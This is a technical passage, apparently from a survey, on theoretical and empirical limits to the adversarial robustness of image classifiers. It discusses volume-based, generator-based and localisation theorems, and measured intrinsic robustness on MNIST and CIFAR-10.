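Forcing a chosen label clearly takes only a moderately larger perturbation. Even for the hardest target label, the error was never more than 6.5 times that of the untargeted attack. There is weaker evidence that this difference vanishes as images grow. The absolute gap in mean squared error does shrink with image size, but mostly because a perturbation of the same length is spread over more values. The extra length needed to force a label rose with image size for two of the three collections. Some of the gap may also be due to tuning, since the researchers tuned the step size for the untargeted attack but kept it fixed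 for the targeted one.

The theorem's weakest point is its assumption that every region keeps at least some fixed volume as images grow. An accurate classifier only has to put the real examples of each class in the right region, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that the volume around those examples shrinks exponentially or faster as resolution rises. They defend the assumption as reasonable for an accurate classifier with a fixed number of labels, because the regions fill the cube and so their average volume is 1/m for m labels, but a fixed average doesn't stop the smallest region from shrinking. In Haoyue Dai's experiments, the network that labelled every random-noise image a cat may well have had a tiny region for dogs.

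At least one region must fill at least 1/m of the cube, so the theorem covers attacks aimed at that label. For the others, the extra distance could grow. If a target region shrinks like 0.9^N, the formula allows an extra length of 71 for 224 by 224 colour images, and the extra mean squared error no longer vanishes. The length of 71 is only an upper limit, and the region may lie much closer to real photographs than a typical point of the cube does. But some small regions are remote, such as the earlier set of black-or-white images with at most a quarter of their pixels white.

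## Classes of images produced by a smooth generator

The cube theorem implies little about photographs because real classes fill so little of the cube. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) avoids volume by assuming that images come from a generator, a function g that turns a list of d random numbers into an image. Each number is drawn independently from the standard bell curve. The list is called the latent vector, and its length d, the latent dimension, is about 100 in the generators tested.

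The size of a class is now the share of generated images that get its label, which equals the Gaussian probability of the latent vectors that g maps into the class region. Static adds almost nothing to this size because a good generator of photographs almost never produces it. The class region still depends on the classifier, as in Dai and Gifford's theorem.

### Smoothness and two kinds of robustness

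The generator g has a modulus of continuity ω if any two latent vectors at distance t give images at most ω(t) apart. The simplest case is ω(t) = Lt, where the Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which g stretches any distance. ω(0) can also be above zero, which lets g jump between separate groups of images, but the theorem then gives no information about changes smaller than the jump.

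Fawzi and colleagues measure two distances from a generated image:

- In-distribution robustness is the distance to the nearest generated image with a different label.
- Unconstrained robustness is the distance to the nearest image of any kind with a different label, so it is never the larger of the two.

Both count changes of prediction, so the theorem also covers a classifier that never errs.

### The theorem

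For each label i, let Φ(aᵢ) be the share of generated images that get some other label. The share of generated images with in-distribution robustness of at most e is then at least

the sum over all labels of Φ(aᵢ + ω⁻¹(e)) − Φ(aᵢ).

If no label covers more than half of the generated images, this is at least

1 − √(π/2) exp(−ω⁻¹(e)²/2).

The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the latent vectors. Let Φ(a) be the mass of the set of vectors whose images are not labelled "ox", and expand this set by t = ω⁻¹(e). The expanded set has mass at least Φ(a + t), so the expansion adds ox vectors with mass at least Φ(a + t) − Φ(a). Each added vector is within t of a vector with another label, so the two images are at most ω(t) = e apart. Summing the lower bounds on mass over all labels gives the theorem.

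The bound is exact if the boundary between two labels is flat in latent space and g stretches every distance by as much as ω allows. Classifiers with crooked boundaries are less robust. Fawzi and colleagues describe a latent space cut into unit cubes with alternating labels, like a checkerboard. With d = 100, a latent step of 0.05 can change the label of at least 99.4% of images, compared with 4% for a flat boundary through the middle of the space.

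### Latent dimension, smoothness and the number of labels

Suppose a classifier gives ten labels equally often. Each aᵢ is then Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28, and the share of images that keep their label under every latent step of length t is at most 10 × (1 − Φ(1.28 + t)). This falls to one half at t = 0.36 and to 1% at t = 1.81. With two equally common labels, the corresponding steps are 0.67 and 2.58, and with a thousand they are 0.20 and 1.17. More labels make every classifier more fragile, but only slowly. (The paper's separate formula for equally common labels has a misprint: the last exponent contains e where it needs ω⁻¹(e).)

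The latent dimension d matters when we convert these steps into distances between images. Two random latent vectors are about √(2d) apart, so their images are on average at most L√(2d) apart. Typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, so a generator that reproduces this spread must have an L of at least 130/√(2d). The table shows what the theorem would imply for ten equally common labels if L equaled this minimum.

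| Latent dimension d | Smallest possible L | Half of images change label within | 99% change label within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 16.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 150,528 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

A real generator stretches some distances much more than others, so its L is larger and the limits are weaker.

### Leaving the set of generated images

Attackers can also leave the set of generated images, but Fawzi and colleagues show that this lowers the limit on robustness by at most a factor of two. From any classifier f, one can build a new classifier that finds the generated image nearest to its input and returns f's label for that image. If a change of length e moves a generated image x to x′ and alters the new classifier's label, the generated image nearest to x′ is at most e from x′, since x itself is that close. That nearest image is therefore at most 2e from x, and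 f labels it differently from x. So the new classifier's unconstrained robustness is at least half of f's in-distribution robustness, and it makes the same mistakes as f on generated images. Running it requires a search through everything the generator can produce.

A similar argument covers attacks that fool two classifiers at once. Suppose the two disagree on at most a share q of generated images, and that no label covers more than ½ − q of them under the first classifier. One and the same change of length e then alters both answers for at least

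1 − √(π/2) exp(−ω⁻¹(e)²/2) − 2q

of the images. If q is 2% and e corresponds to a latent step of 3, this comes to about 95%. Fawzi and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why attacks carry over from one network to another. It is a partial one, because the theorem only shows that a shared change exists. An attacker who works on one network may find a different change, which the other network resists.

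The theorem extends to real photographs if the generator approximates them well. Suppose we can pair photographs with generated images so that the two images in a pair are on average a distance D apart. If ω is concave, the average unconstrained robustness of photographs is at most D above the limit for generated images. This bound can rule out robustness to changes of length 1 only if D is less than 1, which is a demanding standard for a generator. Fawzi and colleagues ran their experiments on generated images rather than photographs.

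### The limit compared with trained networks

The experiments used generative adversarial networks (GANs) trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. In a GAN, the generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images change label, as a percentage of the typical length of a latent vector (third column) or of an image (last two columns).

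| Classifier | Error rate | Latent step | In-distribution change | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN:** limit for all classifiers | | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| Two-layer LeNet | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| **CIFAR-10:** limit for all classifiers | | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
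| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The theorem explains very little of the tested networks' fragility. In latent space, where the theorem's limit on robustness does not depend on the generator's smoothness, the limit is about 2.5 times the measured robustness on SVHN and 4 to 6 times on CIFAR-10. For in-distribution changes to the image, it is 11 to 21 times the measured robustness. For unrestricted changes to CIFAR-10 images, it is 50 times the robustness of the adversarially trained network and about 500 times that of the ordinary Wide ResNet.

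Fawzi and colleagues suspect that the smoothness assumption causes much of the gap, because ω describes the generator's worst-case stretching. They estimated ω from 100 latent vectors by searching around each for the neighbour whose image was farthest away. If the search missed the farthest neighbour, the generator would appear smoother than it is, so the true limit may be even higher.

The CIFAR-10 limit also allows fairly large changes. For a uniform mid-grey image, a change of 10% of its length equals shifting every value by about 13 brightness levels, more than the eight levels that attacks on CIFAR-10 often use.

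### Do photographs come from a smooth generator?

The theorem also applies to people, so if their judgements withstand small changes to images, photographs cannot come from a very smooth generator with a high latent dimension. Fawzi and colleagues therefore infer that a realistic model of photographs should have a low latent dimension or be non-smooth.

The experiments on people fit this inference, unless much more effective changes remain to be found. Changes of length 3.5 barely affected people's choices, and the best attack at length 30 changed most of their answers. With d = 100 and the smallest possible L, changes of length 3.3 would be enough to alter half of all answers, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. An L ten times as large would raise that length to 33, which fits both results. With d = 10,000, L would have to be about a hundred times its smallest possible value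 to give the same length.

Separate classes are a reason to doubt smoothness that does not depend on human vision. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, used the Gaussian inequality to show that a smooth generator has to produce images between any two groups. If it produces few of them, its Lipschitz constant must be large. For two equally common Gaussian groups, each with standard deviation σ in every direction and with centres a distance m apart,

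L ≥ σ exp(m²/8σ²).

With σ = 0.1 and m = 1, L is at least 27,000. If a classifier separates the two groups, Fawzi's theorem guarantees that half of the images are within about 18,000 of an image with a different label. This bound is useless because no two 224 by 224 colour images are more than 388 apart. If there is nothing between the groups, no finite L is possible.

Salmona and colleagues consider it an open question whether photographs form such groups. They note that GANs trained without labels generate celebrity faces well, which may mean that there are no wide gaps between those images. This is weak evidence about images of oxen and traffic lights, which could be much farther apart.

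### One generator per class

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, avoid the gaps by giving each class its own generator. Each generator has to be smooth only within its class, and a small share δ of latent vectors may break the rule. In return, the classifier must make some mistakes. If it mislabels a share a of a class whose generator has constant L, the share of that class within e of a mistake is at least

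Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + e/L) − δ.

For e = L, a classifier that misclassifies 5% of each class can be both correct and robust on at most about 74% of images. If the overall error rate is the same but all the errors fall in one of ten equally common classes, the limit rises to nearly 92%.

To estimate L, Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 latent vectors per class, with 2,000 random neighbours each, and measured how far apart the resulting images were. For generated MNIST digits, L was 7.9 for zeros and 10.3 for fours. For generated ImageNet pictures, it was 10.4 for hartebeests and 14.5 for jeeps. For a single generator of all ten digits, L was 27. At that value, the simplified exponential form of Fawzi's bound is vacuous for changes shorter than 3, as they report, but the exact sum still guarantees that about 18% of the digits can be made to change label by a change of length 3 or less, if the ten labels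 are equally common.

They then trained classifiers on generated images, using several defences, and attacked them. The theoretical limits below are for the version of the theorem in which every class has an error rate of at least 1.5% for digits or 15% for ImageNet pictures.

| Generated images | Length of change | Best accuracy under attack | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% |
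| MNIST | 2 | 83.5% | 97.8% |
| MNIST | 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 1 | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 2 | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 3 | 27.8% | 80.0% |

The true limits are probably higher, because random neighbours tend to miss the direction in which a generator stretches most. If the ImageNet generator stretched much more along one of its 120 latent directions than along the rest, the largest stretch found among 2,000 random neighbours would typically be only about a third of the true maximum.

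Zhang and colleagues also searched for mistakes among generated images only, because a high theoretical limit does not show that any classifier can reach it. Accuracy under this attack was much higher than under the unrestricted one, and closer to the limit. They proved that, for classifiers with a given minimum error rate, the best possible accuracy is the same under both kinds of attack, because a classifier can confine its mistakes to generated images and be correct everywhere else. The accuracy they measured on generated images is therefore evidence that much more robust classifiers exist, though nobody knows how to train them. This measured accuracy may be too high, because the search is difficult and can miss mistakes.

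Zhang and colleagues conclude that claims that adversarial examples are inevitable, such as Fawzi's, do not apply to real image distributions. Their evidence supports this for the generated images and perturbation lengths they tested. How well the conclusion extends to photographs depends on how accurately the generators model them.

### Diffusion models

Both sets of experiments used GANs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. If it works directly on pixel values, the starting noise has as many values as the image, so d = N. The last row of the earlier table shows how severely the theorem would limit robustness if such a model were also very smooth.

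As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an estimate of the Lipschitz constant of a diffusion model's whole map from noise to image, or to have used such a constant in Fawzi's bound. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, proved that a finite constant exists for a common type of diffusion model, but their bound is a product of one factor per step. A factor of 1.01 per step gives about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

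*Conditioning Matters* (2026) describes a way to estimate a related constant for image models, which limits how much the velocity of an image during generation can vary between nearby points. This constant only loosely limits how much the output of the whole map can vary, because differences can grow exponentially during generation. A velocity constant of 10 over one unit of time allows them to grow 22,000-fold.

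In theory, the whole map can be smooth in any dimension. Stéphanovitch's *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2026) proved that flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, has a Lipschitz constant that does not depend on the dimension for a broad family of distributions. The result requires the set of possible images to be convex, so the set must contain the average of any two of its images. The constant also depends on how sharply the density varies. *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that its bound on how much small differences can grow becomes large when the data form strongly separated groups.

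The closest thing to a measurement suggests that at least one widely used model is far from smooth. In *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 images from each of three flat slices through the latent space of a version of Stable Diffusion. The images changed gradually within some regions, but at the boundaries between regions, changing the latent by about 0.00001 switched the image between a mountain and a lion. The pattern continued at smaller scales down to the limits of 16-bit arithmetic, and they conclude that the Lipschitz constant diverges at these boundaries.

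Allowing a few exceptional latent vectors, as Zhang and colleagues do, would not make Fawzi's bound hold for a classifier that separates mountains from lions. If neither kind of picture makes up more than half of the output, the Gaussian inequality implies that most latent vectors lie within a distance of about 2 from a boundary. The steps that the theorem uses to change the label then cross the jump between the two kinds of picture, so the image can change by as much as a mountain differs from a lion.

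## How small a class must be for a robust classifier to exist

The theorems so far describe classes on which every classifier fails. In 2023, Pal and colleagues asked what must be true of the classes if a robust classifier exists, and what would guarantee that one does. They started from the observation that people cope well with small changes to photographs, which seems to conflict with the impossibility theorems.

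A classifier is robust at distance e with error d if at most a share d of all examples can be mislabeled after a change of Euclidean length e or less. Examples it mislabels without any change count towards d.

### Robustness requires a localised class

A class distribution is localised, with constants C, e and d, if at least a share 1 − d of its probability mass lies in a set whose volume is at most

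C exp(−Ne).

According to the paper's Theorem 2.1, if a classifier is robust at distance e with error d, at least one class distribution is localised with the same e and d. The constant C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If all K classes are equally common, every class distribution is localised, with d replaced by Kd and C equal to the volume of the largest region.

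The proof starts from the fact that d is an average over the classes, so at least one class has an error of d or less. Let A be the region with that class's label. The class's safe examples all lie in the core of A, the set of images that stay in A under every change of length e. The Brunn-Minkowski inequality, a lower bound on how much a set's volume grows when another set is added to it point by point, implies that shrinking a high-dimensional set by e removes nearly all its volume. Expanding the core by e never leaves A, so

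Vol(A)^(1/N) ≥ Vol(core)^(1/N) + e Vol(B)^(1/N),

where B is a ball of radius 1. Pal and colleagues scale all images to fit inside B, so A is no larger than B, and the inequality still holds with Vol(A) in place of Vol(B). Rearranging gives

Vol(core) ≤ (1 − e)^N Vol(A) ≤ exp(−Ne) Vol(A).

For 32 by 32 colour images and e = 0.01, the core takes up less than one part in 20 trillion of the region's volume. If the cube of images just fits inside the ball, this e corresponds to a length of 0.28 when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

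### The margin at the edge

The proof also assumes that no example is near the edge of the ball. Otherwise an example could be safe only because the attacker's change would take it out of the ball. Pal and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1, with e no larger than that.

Much of the theorem's conclusion follows from this assumption alone. With a margin of 0.1, all examples lie in a ball of radius 0.9, which has 0.9^N times the volume of the whole ball. Every class is then localised for every e up to 0.1, with C equal to the volume of the whole ball, whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem improves on this by replacing the ball's volume with that of a class region. For equally common classes, the stated constant is the volume of the largest of K regions, which fills at least 1/K of the ball, so the gain is at most a factor of K. The theorem is more informative about proportions,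 since it implies that a robust class has nearly all its examples in a fraction exp(−Ne) of its own region, however small that region is.

No image in the cube is more than 0.5 from the edge, so the margin would rule out all but very short changes. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem gives a version that needs no margin. If a class region fills at most half of the cube, its core has volume at most exp(−πe²)/(2πe), and a robust classifier needs nearly all of the class to lie in that core. If a classifier for 224 by 224 colour images withstands every change of length 12.2, which is enough to shift each value by eight brightness levels, nearly all of the class must fit into about 10^−204 of the cube's volume. This is a weak requirement at that image size, because a box that spans 99.7% of every value's range is small enough.

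Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, proved a similar result for attackers who can change at most k values by any amount. The earlier proof fails here because changing a single value can take any image to the edge of the cube, so they used Talagrand's inequality instead. If V is the volume of the class region, nearly all of the class must fit into a volume of

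exp(−k²/N)/(1 − V).

In this paper they also switched from the term "concentrated" to "localized".

They infer that ImageNet is localised because people still recognise its photographs after a few pixels have changed, but they note that the constants for human vision are unknown. But for 224 by 224 colour images and k = 30, or ten whole pixels, exp(−k²/N) is 0.994, so the class could still fill almost any volume. A class whose region fills half of image space would be limited to 1% of that space only if people could still recognise its images after every change to about 893 values.

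### Small classes can overlap

Localisation does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Suppose a second class, "dawn", has the same distribution as the dusk images, and the two classes are equally common. Each class fits into a fraction 10^−3,072 of image space, but no classifier can be right more than half the time, even without an attacker.

Pal and colleagues therefore add a requirement of separation. Choose a set S for each class. The classes are strongly localised, with constants e, d and g, if

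- each set holds at least a share 1 − d of its own class, and
- at most a share g of each class lies within 2e of any other class's set.

By their Theorem 3.1, some classifier is then robust at distance e with an error of at most d + g.

The proof constructs a classifier that gives the label "ox" to every image within e of the ox set but not within e of any other set, and does the same for every other class. Any image left over gets an arbitrary label. Suppose an example from the ox set is more than 2e from all the other sets. After a change of length e, it is still within e of the ox set and more than e from the others, so its label stays "ox". The only ox examples at risk are the share d outside the ox set and the share g within 2e of another set. In 2024, Pal and colleagues extended this theorem to other distances, including the number of values changed.

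The sets may even cross, as in an example from Pal and colleagues with two thin slabs. Suppose every value runs from −1 to 1. One class is spread evenly over the points whose first value is within 0.005 of zero, and the other over the points whose second value is within 0.005 of zero. The slabs cross where both values are near zero, but only 2.5% of each class lies within 0.02 of the other slab, so some classifier is robust at that distance with an error of at most 2.5%. Each class fills 0.5% of the space, and this share does not shrink as images grow.

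### Separation matters more than volume

The proof of Theorem 3.1 does not use the volume of the sets. In the cube, however, if two classes are far apart, at least one must be small. Ismailov and colleagues' result on distances between sets implies that if two sets are 2e apart, the smaller one has a volume of at most exp(−πe²). This bound is close to the one on the core of a class region.

No construction can reduce the required separation from 2e to e in general, although Pal and colleagues suspect that a better one could. Suppose one class consists of copies of a single image, and the other of copies of an image 1.5e away. The classes are more than e apart, but the image halfway between them is within e of both. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it fails on at least one class.

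By the same argument, if a classifier is robust, the safe examples of any two classes must be more than 2e apart. Otherwise, an image halfway between two of them would need both labels. If we use these safe examples as the sets in the definition, and the K classes are equally common, then d and g are each at most K times the classifier's error. Apart from factors like K, a robust classifier exists exactly when the classes are separated by 2e in this sense.

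*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives an exact condition for a given classifier to be robust on a finite collection of examples. The classifier is robust with error d if and only if, for at least a share 1 − d of the examples, it assigns the example's label to every image within distance e of that example. This is close to the definition of robustness itself, and its main use is to link the two theorems. Chu shows that strong localisation implies the condition for a suitable classifier, and that the condition implies localisation.

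### A class crowded around one point

Pal and colleagues show how a robust classifier can exist despite the impossibility theorems, using two equally common classes on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. Distances are measured along the surface, so they equal angles in radians. The first class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, the pole, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere.

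In high dimensions, almost all of a small cap's area is near its rim. The size of the ring of points at distance t from the pole is proportional to sin(t)^(N−2). For N = 3,072, the ring at distance 0.05 is about 10^922 times smaller than the ring at 0.1. For every distance to be equally likely, the density must be proportional to 1/sin(t)^(N−2), which is infinite at the pole. Shafahi and colleagues' limit on the share of safe examples is proportional to the peak density, so it does not restrict that share for this class.

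A flat cut through the sphere at distance 0.1 from the pole separates the classes perfectly. A change of length e can move a fraction e/0.1 of the first class across the cut, or 10% when e = 0.01. It can move almost none of the second class across, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from the pole.

For N = 3,072, a cut at distance 0.8 from the pole does much better, mislabeling a negligible share of the second class. Changes shorter than 0.7 cannot move any example of the first class across this cut, and they can move only about one in 20,000 examples of the second class across it.

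With this cut, the first class would be just as safe without infinite density if it were spread evenly over its cap. Its peak density would then be about 10^3,075, which is still more than enough to make the impossibility theorem vacuous. With the cut at 0.1, however, a change of 0.001 could move all but about four in 10^14 examples of an evenly spread first class across the cut.

The second class is robust although it covers nearly the whole sphere. The impossibility theorem does not apply to it because it fills more than half of the sphere. The example therefore fits the part of Theorem 2.1 that requires at least one localised class, but not the part about equally common classes. The latter part holds in the ball only because the margin at the edge makes every class localised.

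### Dogs, cats and a classifier that ignores the image

Suppose 95% of all examples are dogs and 5% are cats. A classifier that labels every image "dog" has an error of 5% and, like any constant classifier, is robust at every distance. This is true even if the dogs are spread over the whole image space.

Theorem 2.1 gives little information in this case, because the dog region is the entire space and C is as large as it can be. Pal and colleagues point out that this is not a weakness of the proof, since some simple distributions are barely localised and still allow very robust classifiers. But the classifier's error is low only because cats are rare. It gets every cat wrong, so its error would be 50% if cats were as common as dogs.

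### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

On the cube, both kinds of result follow from the same limit on the core's volume, v = exp(−πe²)/(2πe). At most a fraction Uv of the examples can lie in the core. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that few examples are safe when U is small. For nearly all examples to be safe, U must be at least about 1/v, so the class must be dense somewhere.

Sparse changes give a simple example, similar to one in the 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues. Suppose every value in a dark image lies between 0 and 0.4, and every value in a light image lies between 0.6 and 1. Any dark image then differs from any light one in every value, so a classifier that takes a majority vote over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image withstands any change to 75,263 of them. If each class is spread evenly over its box, its U is about 10^59,901, so the impossibility theorem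 gives no information.

These results are also compatible with the theorems about the error region. Because concentration of measure holds among the dusk images, a classifier that is robust at distance 0.1 on more than half of them must mislabel fewer than 1%. Theorem 3.1 guarantees that such a classifier exists if the other classes are far enough away, but it does not guarantee robustness for a classifier that mislabels more of the images.

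Pal and colleagues see people as evidence that the error-region theorems don't fully rule out robust classifiers, since people sometimes confuse a badly written 5 with a 6 but still seem very robust to small changes. Their own theorems also cover ambiguous digits, because they don't require each image to have a single true label. However, making such mistakes while staying robust conflicts with the error-region theorems only if handwritten digits are spread out as those theorems require.

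### Finding the classifier

Theorem 3.1 does not give a practical method, because its classifier needs a set for each class, and nobody has a description of the set of all dog photographs. Pal and colleagues argue that photographs of dogs and cats are well separated, because a small change to a picture of a dog is unlikely to make it look like a cat. They suggest that networks learn to approximate the two sets well enough for ordinary photographs but not well enough to resist an attack. Their argument relies on human judgement rather than measured distances. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe checking strong localisation for real image classes as generally intractable. Searching for the selected examples in Chu's condition is also NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

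*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the conditions explicit for Gaussian classes. It uses ellipsoids around the class centres as the sets, so one can calculate from the centres and spreads whether the classes are strongly localised. This test can be much stricter than necessary. Suppose two equally common classes have a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, and we want robustness to changes of length 0.5 with an error of at most 1%. If we split the error equally between d and g, the ellipsoids, which here are balls, satisfy the condition only if the centres are about 4.2 apart for 32 by 32 colour images and 10.4 apart for 224 by 224. A flat boundary halfway between the centres achieves the same robustness when they are only 1.47 apart, at either image size. The balls have to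 be large because typical examples are about 0.1√N from their centre.

Even if a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, finding it may take too much computation. Zhao describes a theorem showing that there are learning problems where an efficient algorithm can find an accurate classifier, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find a robust one. Statistical-query algorithms learn only from averages over the data. The theorem does not show that recognising photographs is one of these problems.

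## Measured limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10

A robust classifier can exist even if nobody knows how to train it, so the failures of trained networks do not show how robust a classifier could be on a given set of images. Several groups have tried to estimate that limit directly from standard image datasets. Most measure how slowly an error region of a given size can grow when it is expanded.

### Intrinsic robustness

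*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines intrinsic robustness as the highest robust accuracy any classifier can reach while mislabeling at least a fraction *a* of the examples. Without this minimum error rate, intrinsic robustness would be 100%, because a classifier that is never wrong could reach it.

An attack of size e succeeds on an example exactly when the example is within e of the error region. The share of examples at risk, called the adversarial risk, is therefore the mass of the expanded error region. Conversely, every set E is the error region of some classifier, namely one that gives the true label outside E and a wrong label inside it. Looking for the most robust classifier is thus the same as looking for the set that grows least:

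intrinsic robustness = 1 − (smallest mass of E expanded by e, over all sets E with mass at least a).

In Gaussian space, where the best set is a half-space, 5% grows to 26% for e = 1, so the intrinsic robustness is 74%.

Nobody knows which set grows least for photographs, but any set that someone finds gives a bound. If a set of mass 5% grows to 18%, the smallest possible growth is to 18% or less, so intrinsic robustness is at least 82%. A search of this kind can show that robustness is possible on these images, but not that it is impossible, which is what the theorems are meant to prove.

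### Boxes and balls

A search uses only a sample of images, which it can easily overfit. Suppose the error region consists of tiny balls around 5% of the training images. Few photographs are close to one another, so expanding the balls slightly reaches almost no other training image, and the region seems not to grow. But the region contains almost no new photographs, so its true mass is close to zero.

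Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid this by searching only among simple sets. They use unions of T balls for Euclidean changes, and everything outside T boxes for changes limited by their largest entry. Both the sets and their expansions have to be simple, or the growth estimated from the sample may be wrong. When they tried regions defined by a neural network instead, the results on training images generalized poorly to new images.

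They proved that the smallest growth found in the sample converges to the true minimum as the number of boxes, T, increases, provided the sample has at least T⁴ images. One of their CIFAR-10 estimates used 40 boxes, which would require 2.56 million images, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000. The proof also assumes that the search finds the best arrangement of boxes, and their search may not.

In their search for boxes, they try to keep the error region away from dense clusters of images, because expanding the region would soon take in any cluster it touched. They rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, group those with the smallest distances into T clusters and draw a box around each cluster. The error region is everything outside the boxes. When they use balls instead, they add one at a time, each centred on a training image, and choose the ball whose expansion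 takes in the fewest further images.

On CIFAR-10, with an assumed error rate of at least 5%, the best region found grew to cover 18.1% of new images when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. It grew to cover only 13.7% of the training images, so some overfitting remained.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also compared regions of images with a network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2018, matching each region's starting size to the network's error rate without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the network mislabelled 12.7% of images without an attack and 53.0% under attack, whereas a region of similar starting size grew to only 29.2%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, the network mislabelled 10.7% under attack, much closer to the region's 8.3%. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the network was close to the limit on MNIST, but that concentration of measure could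 not explain the gap on CIFAR-10.

### Why half-spaces work better

Prescott and colleagues suspected that boxes were a poor choice and replaced them with half-spaces, which are optimal for some Gaussian distributions. A half-space is also easy to measure. If it consists of all images x with w·x + b ≤ 0, the distance to it from an image outside is

(w·x + b)/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the largest-change norm, q is 1, so the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights. Expanding a half-space gives another half-space, so the expanded set is no more complicated than the original, and the estimate needs fewer images than one based on many boxes.

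By this formula, a half-space grows slowly if the images vary a lot along w compared with the sum of the absolute weights. Prescott and colleagues start with the principal components, the directions along which the training images vary most. They raise the weights of these directions to various powers, which either evens out the weights or exaggerates their differences, and place the boundary so that the half-space holds the required share of images. They keep the half-space that grows least.

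The researchers tested their method on 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian distribution with 784 values, for which the correct answer is known. With an error rate of 5% and changes of up to 1 per value, the best possible region grows to cover 25.95% of the distribution. The region their method found grew to 26.4%, and the one the box search found grew to 89.8%. With an error rate of 50%, the box search found no region that left any sample safe.

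The next table shows the adversarial risk on new images for the best region each method found.

| Images | Assumed minimum error | Largest change per value | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
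| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The MNIST row for changes of 0.3 overturns the earlier conclusion that Madry's network was close to the limit for MNIST. The network was close only to the limit found by the box search. The half-space contains 1.25% of new digits, about the same as the network's error rate, but grows to only 1.75% when changes of 0.3 are allowed.

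The share of images at risk can grow this slowly for photographs because their pixel values tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the average pixel value of each photograph follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.15, and a classifier mislabels the darkest 5%. Shifting every pixel value by 8/255 moves the average by 0.031, about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the share at risk rises only to 7.6%. For images of static the same size as CIFAR-10 images, that shift is six standard deviations, as with the brightness classifier, and would put almost every image at risk.

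However, error regions can grow slowly in the largest-change norm even for images of static, if the regions depend on a single pixel value. If a classifier errs whenever that value is below 0.05, changes of 8/255 raise the share of images at risk from 5% to 8.1%. A low figure in this norm is therefore weak evidence that photographs differ from the distributions in the impossibility theorems.

The contrast is sharper when changes are measured by Euclidean distance. For static, any region that holds 5% of the images holds at least 79% after it is expanded by 0.98. On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a union of five balls whose share grew from 5.1% to only 6.6% at that distance. The share held by a single half-space, found with a method from *Adversarial Spheres*, grew just as little.

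### What a slow-growing region proves

Prescott and colleagues chose the half-space using half of the images and measured its growth on the other 30,000, so the 6.3% figure has a statistical error of about 0.14 percentage points and does not depend on the convergence theorem. A better region could only lower the figure, and not below the 5% it starts with. Intrinsic robustness at 8/255 for the distribution that CIFAR-10 samples therefore lies between about 93.7% and 95%.

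The classifier behind this figure gives the correct label to every image outside the half-space, including images an attacker has changed. Its construction uses the true labels, and Prescott and colleagues note that it may not be learnable. The estimate measures only the harm from a required 5% error rate when the errors fall where they do the least damage.

They conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of the fragility of existing classifiers on these collections. The evidence does refute the claim that a 5% error rate alone makes a CIFAR-10 classifier fail on most images at 8/255. But it provides little information about the error regions that training produces. In the earlier example of images that differ mainly in brightness, two error regions of the same mass differed by a factor of thousands in their distance from a typical image. If networks tend to make mistakes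 along directions in which photographs vary little, that small variation still helps explain why so many photographs are close to a mistake.

### Mistakes where the labels are unclear

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) object that these estimates ignore the labels. Randomly reassigning the labels would make the task impossible to learn but would not change the estimates.

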